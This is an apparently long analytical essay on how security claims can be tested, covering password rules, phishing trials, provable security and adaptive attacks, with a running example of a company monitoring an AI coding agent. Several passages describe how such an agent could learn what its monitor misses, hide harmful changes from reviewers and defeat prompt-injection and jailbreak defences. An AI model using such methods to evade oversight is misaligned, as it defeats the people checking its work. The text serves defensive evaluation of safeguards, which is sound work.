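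Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and no difference appears, the claim is wrong. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter of the measure can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

### How researchers argued out the password rules

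People did eventually abandon the password rules, so it is too strong to say that such rules are never dropped in practice. Researchers brought this about by testing the mechanism by which the rules were supposed to work, without trying to settle whether the rules were necessary.

A composition rule, which requires certain kinds of character, works only if it leads people to choose unpredictable passwords. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" when the rule demands a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" when it also demands a symbol. Attackers know these habits. Analyses of stolen password databases showed that the rules helped less than their supporters had thought, while making passwords much harder to use and remember. Herley and van Oorschot also cite a study by Weir and colleagues, which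 found that the usual formula for estimating password strength corresponded poorly to how well passwords resisted guessing.

Expiry rules, which force people to change their passwords every few months, depend on a different assumption, that the new password will shut out an intruder who knows the old one. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Herley and van Oorschot regard this as a severe test that the assumption failed.

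In 2017, NIST only discouraged composition rules and periodic password changes. Dark Reading's *NIST Drops Password Complexity, Mandatory Reset Rules* reported that a later draft changed "should not" to "shall not". The final version, published in July 2025, keeps the stronger wording, so organisations that follow it may not impose either kind of rule, although they must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection, or eight if the user also needs a second form of proof. Organisations must also reject passwords on a list of common, expected or stolen ones.

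Researchers refuted the claim that composition rules reliably produce passwords that are hard to guess. They did not refute the claim that the rules are necessary for security, but without the first claim there was little reason to believe it. The evidence is also mostly about guessing, and less about how often intruders take over accounts. NIST notes that phishing and software that records keystrokes work as well against a complicated password as against a simple one. Its case for longer passwords also depends on the attack. When someone types guesses into a login page, a limit on the number of attempts provides much of the protection. Length matters far more when an attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and can try billions of guesses a second. Because NIST states these conditions, its new rule is easier to test than the old ones were.

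### What large trials found about phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Early studies, often in laboratories, found that this embedded training helped, and a large industry now sells it.

The claim "Staff need training to be secure" is unfalsifiable, but researchers can send fake phishing emails to test whether trained staff are less likely to click. They do not have to wait for an attacker, and everyone in the study faces the situation in which training ought to help, which Herley calls the condition.

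Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, reported a 15-month trial in which a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The company randomly assigned them to 12 groups, which differed in the warnings on the emails, the feedback people got for reporting one, and whether people saw a training page after falling for one. The half of employees who were eligible for the training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155. The claim that the training made people safer was wrong at this company.

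The warnings did much better. Employees who saw none clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The extra detail made no significant difference. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, and Lain and colleagues acknowledge that people may have learned to associate them with exercises. In ordinary use, a warning would also appear on harmless emails, and staff might start ignoring it.

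*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from ten designs. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group. The training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%) and the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before, although this comparison was not randomised.

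The design of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. If an organisation with no control group had sent the vacation message first and the password message last, it might have seen its click rate fall from 31% to 2% and wrongly credited the training.

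Ho and colleagues also found a likely reason for the small effect. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed only 24% of them. The trial is strong evidence against the claim that showing people a training page protects them much, but weaker evidence about what they would learn if they studied it. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those in the interactive groups who did not, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with. Spring and colleagues' interest in mechanisms is useful here, because the organisation could not have learned from the click rate alone whether people were ignoring the lesson or failing to learn from it.

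The two trials differ on whether the training helps slightly or does some harm. Ho and colleagues suggest that the format may partly explain the difference. Lain and colleagues tested a page much like the static pages at UC San Diego Health, where people who completed several static sessions became more likely to click. But those people saw the page so often because they had already fallen for several emails, and the groups that received static pages still did better than the control group on most of the emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may instead have given people false reassurance. In their survey, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 of the 1,000 people approached completed the survey, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Both trials give good reason to doubt that such training brings a large benefit,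 though neither measured whether it prevented real break-ins.

### The company's claim in three forms

The company with the million code changes can learn from both cases. Suppose it is deciding whether a second person should review every change its monitor flags. In the earlier example, the protocol stopped about 81 in 100 harmful changes with the monitor on its middle setting and one alert reviewer for each flagged change. The company might want to claim that a second reviewer is needed, that the safeguards are sufficient, or that the extra review reduces harm. It can put each claim in a form that evidence could refute.

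| What the company wants to say | A version that evidence could refute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "We need a second reviewer." | With one reviewer, the protocol will stop fewer than 90 in 100 harmful changes planted by the red team. | A test with one reviewer in which the protocol stops clearly more than 90 in 100. |
| "Our safeguards are sufficient." | A red team that has studied the monitor and its past decisions will not get a harmful change accepted in four weeks. | One accepted harmful change. |
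| "A second reviewer reduces harm." | A second reviewer will at least halve the share of planted harmful changes that get through, for no more than 1,700 extra hours of work a month. | A randomised comparison that rules out so large a reduction, or a higher cost. |

The version about need can be refuted because it replaces "secure" with a score on a test, but the company chose the threshold of 90 in 100. If the company defines a protocol as safe only above 90, the second reviewer may become "necessary" by definition, just as a longer password did. The company therefore needs a separate reason to think that reaching 90 makes real harm less likely.

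The claim of sufficiency is the easiest to refute, since the red team needs to succeed only once. That is a strength, provided the company decides beforehand what counts as a success. Otherwise, if both reviewers accept a harmful change and an engineer happens to remove it an hour later, the company may be tempted to discount it. If the red team fails, the result shows only that one team, with the knowledge and time it had, failed against one version of the agent.

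If the red team succeeds, the company will probably repair the protocol and revise its claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends revising security claims in response to counterexamples. It draws on Popper's account of science and on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through proofs and refutations. The advice works well for claims that a safeguard is sufficient, but no one will ever find the counterexamples needed to revise a claim that a safeguard is necessary. A company that merely adds "except for attacks of that type" narrows its claim without gaining any new evidence, so a red team should also try to break the revised protocol.

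To test the claim about reduced harm, the company can plant harmful changes and randomly assign each to one reviewer or two, without telling the reviewers which changes it planted. About 19% of harmful changes currently get through. By a standard calculation, about 280 planted changes in each group would give the company a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 19% to 9.5%. More planted changes would be better, because the company also wants to recognise a real reduction that is too small to justify the work.

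This third form seems the most useful for deciding which safeguards to keep, because it compares a safeguard's benefit with the time it takes and can justify removing it. If the second reviewer only lowered the share from 19% to 18%, the company could spend those 1,700 hours on something else. The claim of sufficiency matters more for deciding whether to use the agent at all, since a bad protocol may still be bad after a large improvement.

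### Harms too rare for a trial

All three versions count planted changes, as the phishing trials counted clicks on fake emails. Counting real harm would be better, and the company can do this for common harms. It could randomly assign software teams to have one reviewer or two and compare how many service failures each group has over a year. Ordinary bugs would cause most of those failures, so the result would be better evidence about mistakes than about deliberate sabotage.

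This method can't practically test safeguards against catastrophes caused by AI agents, because the trial would need about 100 catastrophes. To have a 90% chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the rate of some harm, researchers need roughly 100 cases of that harm across the two groups, however rare it is. Herley considers an attack that affects one user in a million each year, and estimates that a trial of any countermeasure would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. Observing 100 cases of that attack would require following more than 100 million users for a year.

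A trial would show a safeguard's value sooner if the safeguard prevented the harm entirely, but several disasters would still have to happen in the group without it. Nobody should run such a trial, and the agents under study would be obsolete long before it ended. The calculation also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, but an agent that waited for one good opportunity would leave no earlier cases to count.

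For these harms, developers have to rely on evidence about intermediate steps: whether the agent could do the damage, whether the monitor detects attempts, and whether reviewers act on what it flags. Claims about each step can be falsifiable even though the claim about catastrophe cannot be tested in practice. But the steps together may not produce the expected result, as the phishing trials illustrate. A training page may contain sound advice and still do little good if people close it at once.

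### What near-miss records can supply

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. For example, the monitor might pass a harmful change that an engineer notices before release. Near misses should be more common than similar events that cause harm, and the company can study them without anyone having been hurt.

A near miss can refute a particular claim. If the company believes its monitor catches every attempt to disable logging, one attempt that the monitor missed and an engineer caught proves that belief wrong. Near misses can also reveal methods missing from the threat model and show which safeguard stopped each attempt.

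Lain and colleagues' phishing study included something like a near-miss record. The company gave staff a button in their email program to report suspicious messages. In the last five months of the study, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced 252 large campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails that had reached staff despite the company's filter. Reports also came quickly, with about a tenth of those in the tests with fake emails arriving within five minutes. The work was manageable because software sorted the reports first, leaving people to decide only 689 of the 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the exercise.

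Such a record contains only what somebody noticed. Unusually, the company could estimate how much its staff were missing, because it had sent the fake emails itself. Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 fakes, or about 9%. Staff who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fakes they received, while those who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop workers, reported 7.6%. A real campaign aimed at the shops would therefore have produced fewer reports than one of the same size aimed at head office.

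An AI developer can calibrate its own records in the same way, by planting harmless stand-ins for harmful actions and counting how many of them staff report. If staff report 9% of the planted actions, ten reports of real harmful actions might mean that more than 100 took place. That estimate assumes that real actions are as easy to notice as planted ones. An agent hiding its work would make the real ones harder to notice, so the true number could be much higher.

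Changes in the number of reported near misses are also hard to interpret. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received positive feedback on a correct report later reported more. If the number rises after a company starts thanking its staff, people may be reporting more even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A fall may mean that the agent is behaving better or that people have stopped looking.

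For each event, the company should record how it was discovered, which safeguards had already failed, and whether the red team had planted it. Suppose the monitor passed a harmful change, the first reviewer approved it in a spot check, and the second reviewer happened to notice an odd file name. A summary would list one harmful change attempted and one stopped. But the details should make the company less confident in its protocol, because two safeguards failed and the third succeeded largely by luck.

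## What a proof about a model says about a real system

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas red teams and near-miss records reveal only those that somebody tried or noticed. Cryptographers have relied on such proofs for decades and call this approach "provable security". Each proof shows that breaking a system, as modelled, would require solving a problem believed to be hard. Most of the trouble with these proofs has arisen because the model may not match the real system and the problem may be easier than believed.

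### How a security proof works

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides the work of proving a system secure into a description of the system, definitions, assumptions and the proof. A cryptographer who has designed a way of encrypting messages begins by describing it exactly, including how it generates keys and what each party has to check.

Next she defines the adversary by stating how much computing time it has and what it may do, such as request encryptions of messages it chooses. She also defines what counts as a break. Under one common definition, the adversary receives an encryption of one of two messages and breaks the scheme if it can tell which one noticeably more often than by guessing, which would be right half the time. This standard is strict, because learning even a little about the message counts as a break.

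She then states an assumption, for example that nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. The proof, called a reduction, shows how to turn any successful adversary into a method of factoring such numbers. She doesn't need to know how the adversary works, because the reduction uses only the adversary's inputs and outputs. So if the assumption is true, nobody can break the scheme.

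The strength of the guarantee depends on how much work the recipe adds. Suppose factoring takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps, and the recipe needs 2²⁰ times as many steps as the adversary. The adversary then needs at least 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. If the recipe needs 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, the theorem is still correct, but it guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2²⁸ steps, which a laptop can do in under a second. Herley and van Oorschot cite real examples in which the proofs, at the recommended settings, guaranteed only that an attack would take more than a tiny fraction of a second, or no less than zero time.

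### Can a proof do what testing cannot?

The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk argued that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a scheme are infeasible. Testers may try a million attacks and miss the one that works. In a passage that Herley and van Oorschot quote, he concluded that the only way to show infeasibility is to build a formal model and reason about it.

They accept his point about testing but answer that a proof cannot show this of a real system either. Only observation can show whether the system fits the model, as they objected to Schneider. They compare this with geometry, where Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms but only measurement can show whether the space around us obeys them. Another cryptographer, Victor Shoup, wrote that a proof leaves the attacker nothing but "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". That is true of an attacker in the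 model, but a real attacker can steal the key instead.

Krawczyk's argument still has some force after this reply. A proof lets the designer concentrate on whether the model fits the real system, instead of worrying about an endless list of possible attacks and whether the system was built as designed. How much that helps depends on how well people can judge the fit, and their record at this is mixed.

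### Where the models failed

In the 1980s, John McLean challenged the definition of security in the Bell-LaPadula model. Under the model, nobody may read documents above their clearance, and no program may copy secrets down to a lower level. A theorem states that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and every step leads to another secure state. McLean imagined a system that responds to any request by lowering everything to the lowest classification, after which anyone may read anything. Every state satisfies the definition, so by the theorem the system is secure, even though it doesn't protect secrets.

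David Bell, one of the model's creators, disputed the criticism. If, as a defender can say, classifications were never meant to change in that way, then the protection comes from a further rule about who may change them, which the theorem does not include.

A definition of security can also be so weak that every system meets it. *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a post on a computer scientist's blog, recounts a conversation with a developer who believed that if his operating system satisfied a certain formula, it had no leaks. The blogger proved that every function satisfies the formula, so even a correct proof that the operating system satisfied it would have shown nothing about leaks. The developer calmly replied that they would have to find another formula to prove.

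Researchers proved a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers, secure under a sensible definition, but two cryptographers later attacked it successfully. The model had left out the different ways in which real programs report errors, and those differences revealed small amounts of information about the encrypted data. The theorem remained true. The attackers and a co-author pointed out that no science offers absolute guarantees. Herley and van Oorschot also quote a harsher critic, who called the attack a variant of the type the proof was supposed to exclude, and a user who had relied on the proof would probably agree with the critic.

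Bluetooth had a similar failure on a larger scale. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of the security of one way of connecting two devices. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all implementations. Koblitz and Menezes traced the proof's failure to a simplification, because Lindell's version had the devices' final check cover the full values they had exchanged, while the standard's check covered only part of them. His version would have detected the attack almost every time. Anyone could have compared the two documents during those nine years, but the proof may have made people less inclined to do so.

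### Bugs in verified software

Programmers can also prove that a program does what its specification requires, which is called formal verification. In 1984 the computer scientist Tony Hoare described a program as a logical statement of everything it may do, and said programmers could prove its design correct before building it. By 1996 he had concluded that the world did not suffer much from the problem this research was meant to solve. Marvin Schaefer had already warned in 1989 that people who trusted formal methods too much and skipped further testing might gain only a false sense of security.

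In their 2017 paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that spread their work over several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong answers. They looked for bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified but found none there. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools.

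This is good evidence for using verification, but also against relying on it alone. The proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs were in a small part of the code that someone could identify beforehand. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool for that part, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The quarrel among cryptographers

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes began their criticism well before most of these cases. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics was of limited relevance to cryptography and often produced misleading papers. They preferred the term "argument" for security, because people expect to be able to question an argument, while a "proof" suggests certainty and discourages outsiders from reading it.

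The paper divided cryptographers. When the *Journal of Cryptology* published it, an *Editor's Note* (2007) placed it in a new category of "position papers" and acknowledged that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Koblitz renewed the criticism that year in a mathematical magazine, and several prominent cryptographers, including Krawczyk, replied in letters. A hostile blog post, *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, collected the letters.

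Krawczyk had a personal reason to reply. According to Koblitz and Menezes, he had designed a faster variant of an existing protocol by omitting a check that his proof did not seem to need. The original designers had added the check to stop a known attack. His proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were open to the same attack.

Goldreich (2006) gave the fullest answer in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else because its systems face an adversary. The attacks that damage a system are usually ones its designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. In his view, a designer can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing power, but not about its strategy. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of using rigorous analysis when it agreed with their intuition and ignoring it when it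 did not.

Goldreich also argued that proving a system secure from a simple assumption is better than just assuming the system is secure, because people can judge simple assumptions better than complicated ones. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined it, they doubted that any could exist for hard problems. They later proved that such procedures exist if some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. Most people find that assumption easy to believe, but without the proof they would have had little reason to believe that zero-knowledge proofs exist.

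The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Goldreich dislikes the term "provable security" too. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose precision, rule out whole categories of attack so that testers can concentrate on others, and sometimes reveal a weakness when an attempted proof fails. They add that changing a design to make a proof work can introduce new weaknesses outside the model. Their list of failures doesn't establish that proofs do harm on balance, which would require comparing how often people break proved designs and unproved ones of similar age and importance. Goldreich's appeal to experience, that systems built without rigour usually get broken, also lacks this comparison.

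### When a hard problem looks less hard

Even if the reduction is flawless and the model is accurate, the system will be insecure if the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy. In November 2026, an important hardness assumption came into question.

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so NIST has standardised replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit than unstructured lattices would. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits this structure.

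The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains the result in terms of how the attack's running time grows. For a structured part of size *n*, and with the number of parts fixed, the running time is about *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply the attacker's work by 2¹⁷, or about 130,000. If the work grew as 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶. Making the structured parts larger therefore adds much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had thought.

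At the sizes people use, the new algorithm is far slower than the older attacks, which are already impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake while hurriedly changing keys was the greater risk. But he wanted cryptographers to reassess the strength of those keys.

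Aaronson (2026) was gloomier in *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the paper came out. He thought the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalled asking in 2022 why anyone would accept the extra structure just to get smaller keys. These judgements are compatible because researchers have lost a general assumption about how difficulty grows, while the narrower assumption that ML-KEM is out of reach at its present size still stands. Users depend on the narrower assumption, but the general one was a large part of the reason for believing it.

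NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST named no algorithms and gave no technical details in its statement. NIST's confidence may well be justified, but it did not say what finding would change its mind. The review group's estimate is more useful as evidence because another cryptographer can recalculate it for a named standard and publish a lower figure.

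A separate disclosure was more serious for encryption already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in certain encryption methods now used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there from the start, and NIST's new standards do not share them. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public, and withheld the methods. Before that announcement, Hurst (2026) wrote in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular problem, but that how hard the problem is remains open. He and another specialist, Filippo Valsorda, had read the same NSA advisory and disagreed about whether it implied a break in one widely used family of systems.

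### What a proof leaves people to doubt

The lattice episode also shows how a proof can be useful when its assumption is in doubt. Cryptographers knew at once which standards to re-examine, because the designers had stated which problem each one depended on. They could also see that systems based on unstructured lattices had become more trustworthy, because Anthropic found no better attack on those lattices and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. If the designers had only reported that their systems had passed many tests, nobody could have sorted them so quickly.

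A proof concentrates doubt on a few stated assumptions, where people can then direct their effort. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, holds that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. She helped found modern cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction is sound. The Cryptography Incident Review Group applied it by asking AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood their attempts, and how much effort they had spent on each. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly.

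The benefit is limited to assumptions that somebody has written down. The missing error reports in SSH were not on anyone's list.

### What a company could prove about its AI agent

The company with the million code changes could use proofs for the software around its agent. It might prove that the agent's account cannot alter the monitor, or that no change enters the codebase without a recorded approval. These are precise statements about ordinary programs, and Schneider's theorem about reference monitors indicates which such rules a program can enforce. The company would still need to check that its administrators had set the permissions as the model assumes, and that reviewers had not given the agent their passwords. An engineer can do these checks in an afternoon and repeat them every week.

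Proving that the agent will not write a harmful change is much harder. Herley and van Oorschot observe that Hoare's view of a program as a logical statement no longer suits systems that learn from unconstrained real-world data. Nobody wrote down what such a system should do in each case, so there is no specification to compare it with. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and any definition the company invents could fail to rule anything out, like the formula that every function satisfied.

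The cryptographers' method doesn't transfer easily to the monitor. To use it, the company would have to show that any agent able to get a harmful change past the monitor could also solve some famous hard problem. There is no obvious reason this would be true, since disguising a harmful change may be easy.

Even a proof about the surrounding software may depend on the agent's limits. If the company protects its approvals with digital signatures, it assumes the agent cannot forge them. Outside attackers have usually been less skilled than the researchers who vouch for a scheme, but here the adversary could be a model like the ones that found the recent weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to keep the models from helping to develop such attacks.

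### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover the AI system's effects as well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model may include probabilities, so the guarantee could be that the chance of a certain harm is below a stated figure.

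This applies the pattern of provable security to a far larger object, and critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, too complex to model in enough detail. Herley and van Oorschot made the first objection to Krawczyk. It applies equally to bridges, yet engineers design those successfully with imperfect models. The second objection is more damaging because engineers have tested their equations for steel against a great many bridges, while nobody has a comparable model of how people respond to what an AI system tells them. An adversary would also look for places where the model is wrong, as attackers did with SSH.

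The proposal has attracted funding, including a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The largest relevant advance has come from elsewhere, as AI systems have become better at writing proofs. The proofs in Anthropic's lattice papers, for example, are machine-checked in the language Lean, according to The Record. Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier therefore looks much more feasible than it did in 2024. However, making proofs easier to write does not make a world model more accurate, and someone still has to compare the model with the real world.

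The approach is most promising where the model can be small. The company could require every change that touches customer records to come with a proof that no customer's account can read another's data. It would not need to trust the agent that wrote the proof, since a short, well-tested program can check it. Reviewers could spend their time on the specification, which might be a page long, and on whether it leaves out any way the data could leak.

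## What a test shows when the adversary adapts

The company with the million code changes can prove some things about the software around its agent, but it has to rely on tests to assess the monitor's judgement. How far it can trust those tests depends on why the safeguard might fail.

### Chance, change and opposition

A failure is random when it doesn't result from someone exploiting a weak point. For example, a network fault might cause the monitor to skip one change in ten thousand. The company can estimate this rate by counting skipped changes, and the estimate will still hold next month if the network stays the same. Very rare faults are hard to find this way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

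The environment can also change. Suppose the company's engineers adopt a new programming language, and the monitor, tuned on the old one, starts to miss more harmful code changes. Last year's detection rate is now out of date. But nobody chose the new language to evade the monitor, so the company can correct the figure by testing the monitor on a fresh sample of its code.

An adaptive adversary studies the defence and changes its attack in response. If the agent can see which of its past changes the monitor flagged, it can make its next harmful change resemble the ones that passed. A fresh sample of last month's changes won't help the company much, because the agent chooses its next change based on what the monitor misses.

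### The worst attack found and the worst attack possible

Let *A* be the set of all attacks that the adversary could feasibly carry out. Let *f*(*a*) be the failure rate of the defence under attack *a*, meaning the share of attempts with that attack that succeed. An adversary who discovers the best attack will use it, so safety depends on the largest value of *f* anywhere in *A*. A red team tries only some attacks, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and estimates *f* for those. Since they all belong to *A*,

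max { *f*(*a*₁), …, *f*(*a*ₙ) } ≤ max { *f*(*a*) : *a* in *A* }.

Apart from sampling error, the worst rate the red team finds is a lower bound on the true worst rate. Trying more attacks can raise the bound but never lower it. Unless the team has tried everything in *A*, its failed attempts do not provide an upper bound.

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. The company ran such a test when its red team devised five hundred changes without examining the monitor. The monitor caught them all, so by a standard calculation the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 0.6% of changes of that kind. If the monitor had caught all of five thousand changes, the figure would be 0.06%. But the larger test would provide no more information about kinds of change the red team never thought of, and the monitor might miss nine in ten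 of those.

When a red team tests many attacks, sampling error can inflate the highest measured success rate. Suppose the team tries 50 attacks 20 times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 5%. More likely than not, at least one will succeed in four or more of its 20 attempts, an apparent rate of at least 20%. The team should repeat its best attack on fresh cases before reporting its success rate.

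Average success rates can also understate the risk. If three attacks each work on a different third of the company's projects, each succeeds about 33% of the time, but an adversary who picks the right attack for each project succeeds every time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore recommend scoring each case by the attack that does best on it.

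Two defences are also hard to compare when testing gives only a lower bound on how often each can be beaten. If red teams get past one monitor 10% of the time and another 20%, the first monitor may be better, or its red team may have been less inventive. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest designed with this problem in mind, in which the organisers ran every attack entered against every defence entered. That made the comparison fairer, although a defence could still win because nobody had entered an attack that would beat it.

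Only a proof can supply an upper bound. For programs that recognise images, researchers can sometimes prove that no small alteration to a particular image will cause a mistake. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the images examined, so they guarantee less than proofs in cryptography do.

### Assume the attacker knows the defence

Testers have to decide what the attacker knows. Most follow Kerckhoffs's principle, published by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except the key.

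One practical reason is that many people have to know a system's design, and any of them may reveal it. A company can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design may take years. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by using the system. The other reason is logical: extra knowledge adds attacks to *A* and takes none away. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will therefore also withstand an ignorant one with the same resources, but not necessarily the reverse.

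Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence for AI agents. MELON's designers relied on attackers not knowing the details of a hidden check. An automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with full information about the check and 76% of the time with none, so secrecy helped a little, but the defence still failed in most cases.

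The principle suits the company because its agent works in the codebase and may come across the monitor's code or documents about it. The company can still keep secret which unflagged changes its reviewers will check, since it can draw a new random list every day.

### The record in machine learning

Machine learning offers unusually good evidence about what happens when informed attackers retest published defences. Around 2013, researchers showed that changes too slight for people to notice could make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they can state the threat model precisely. For example, an attacker may be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

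In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten methods of detecting altered images. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and tested the methods against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know there was a detector. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple images. One detector could catch 70% of altered photographs only by wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

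The most resistant detector forced the attacker to alter photographs about five times as much, although people still could not see the difference. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then worked out what was wrong with the attack, and the revised version succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, readers would have thought the detector was more secure than it was.

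Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The designers all claimed, without proof, that their methods held against a fully informed attacker. Seven of the defences appeared strong because a side effect made standard attack programs fail without removing the flaws those programs look for. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits the designers had set. One group of designers had dismissed a stronger kind of attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and the share of images the defended program recognised correctly fell from 32.8% to zero.

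The claims for the other two defences held. Both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it to recognise the altered images. These claims were modest, since the better defence got only 47% of images right under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands strong tests. However, it is hard to apply to large models, protects poorly against kinds of alteration left out of training, and makes models less accurate on ordinary images.

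In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen more defences from leading conferences, which they had chosen for variety before knowing the results. By then nearly all designers were trying adaptive attacks on their own work, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. All thirteen still did substantially worse than their designers had reported. The designers of twelve accepted the findings, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

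Nasr and colleagues then retested twelve defences for language models against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. The defences included extra instructions to the model, further training, separate filters and hidden checks. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers tailored an attack to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, a fixed set of known attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

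The table gives the share of cases in which five of these defences held.

| Retest | Defence | Against a weaker or static attack | Against a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Program trained to detect altered digits | 98.5% | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Recoding of images combined with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Set of detectors, at a false positive rate of 5% | 30% | 11% |
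| Nasr and colleagues | Extra instructions to a language model | up to 99% | under 5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Language model trained to resist prompt injection | 98% | 4% |

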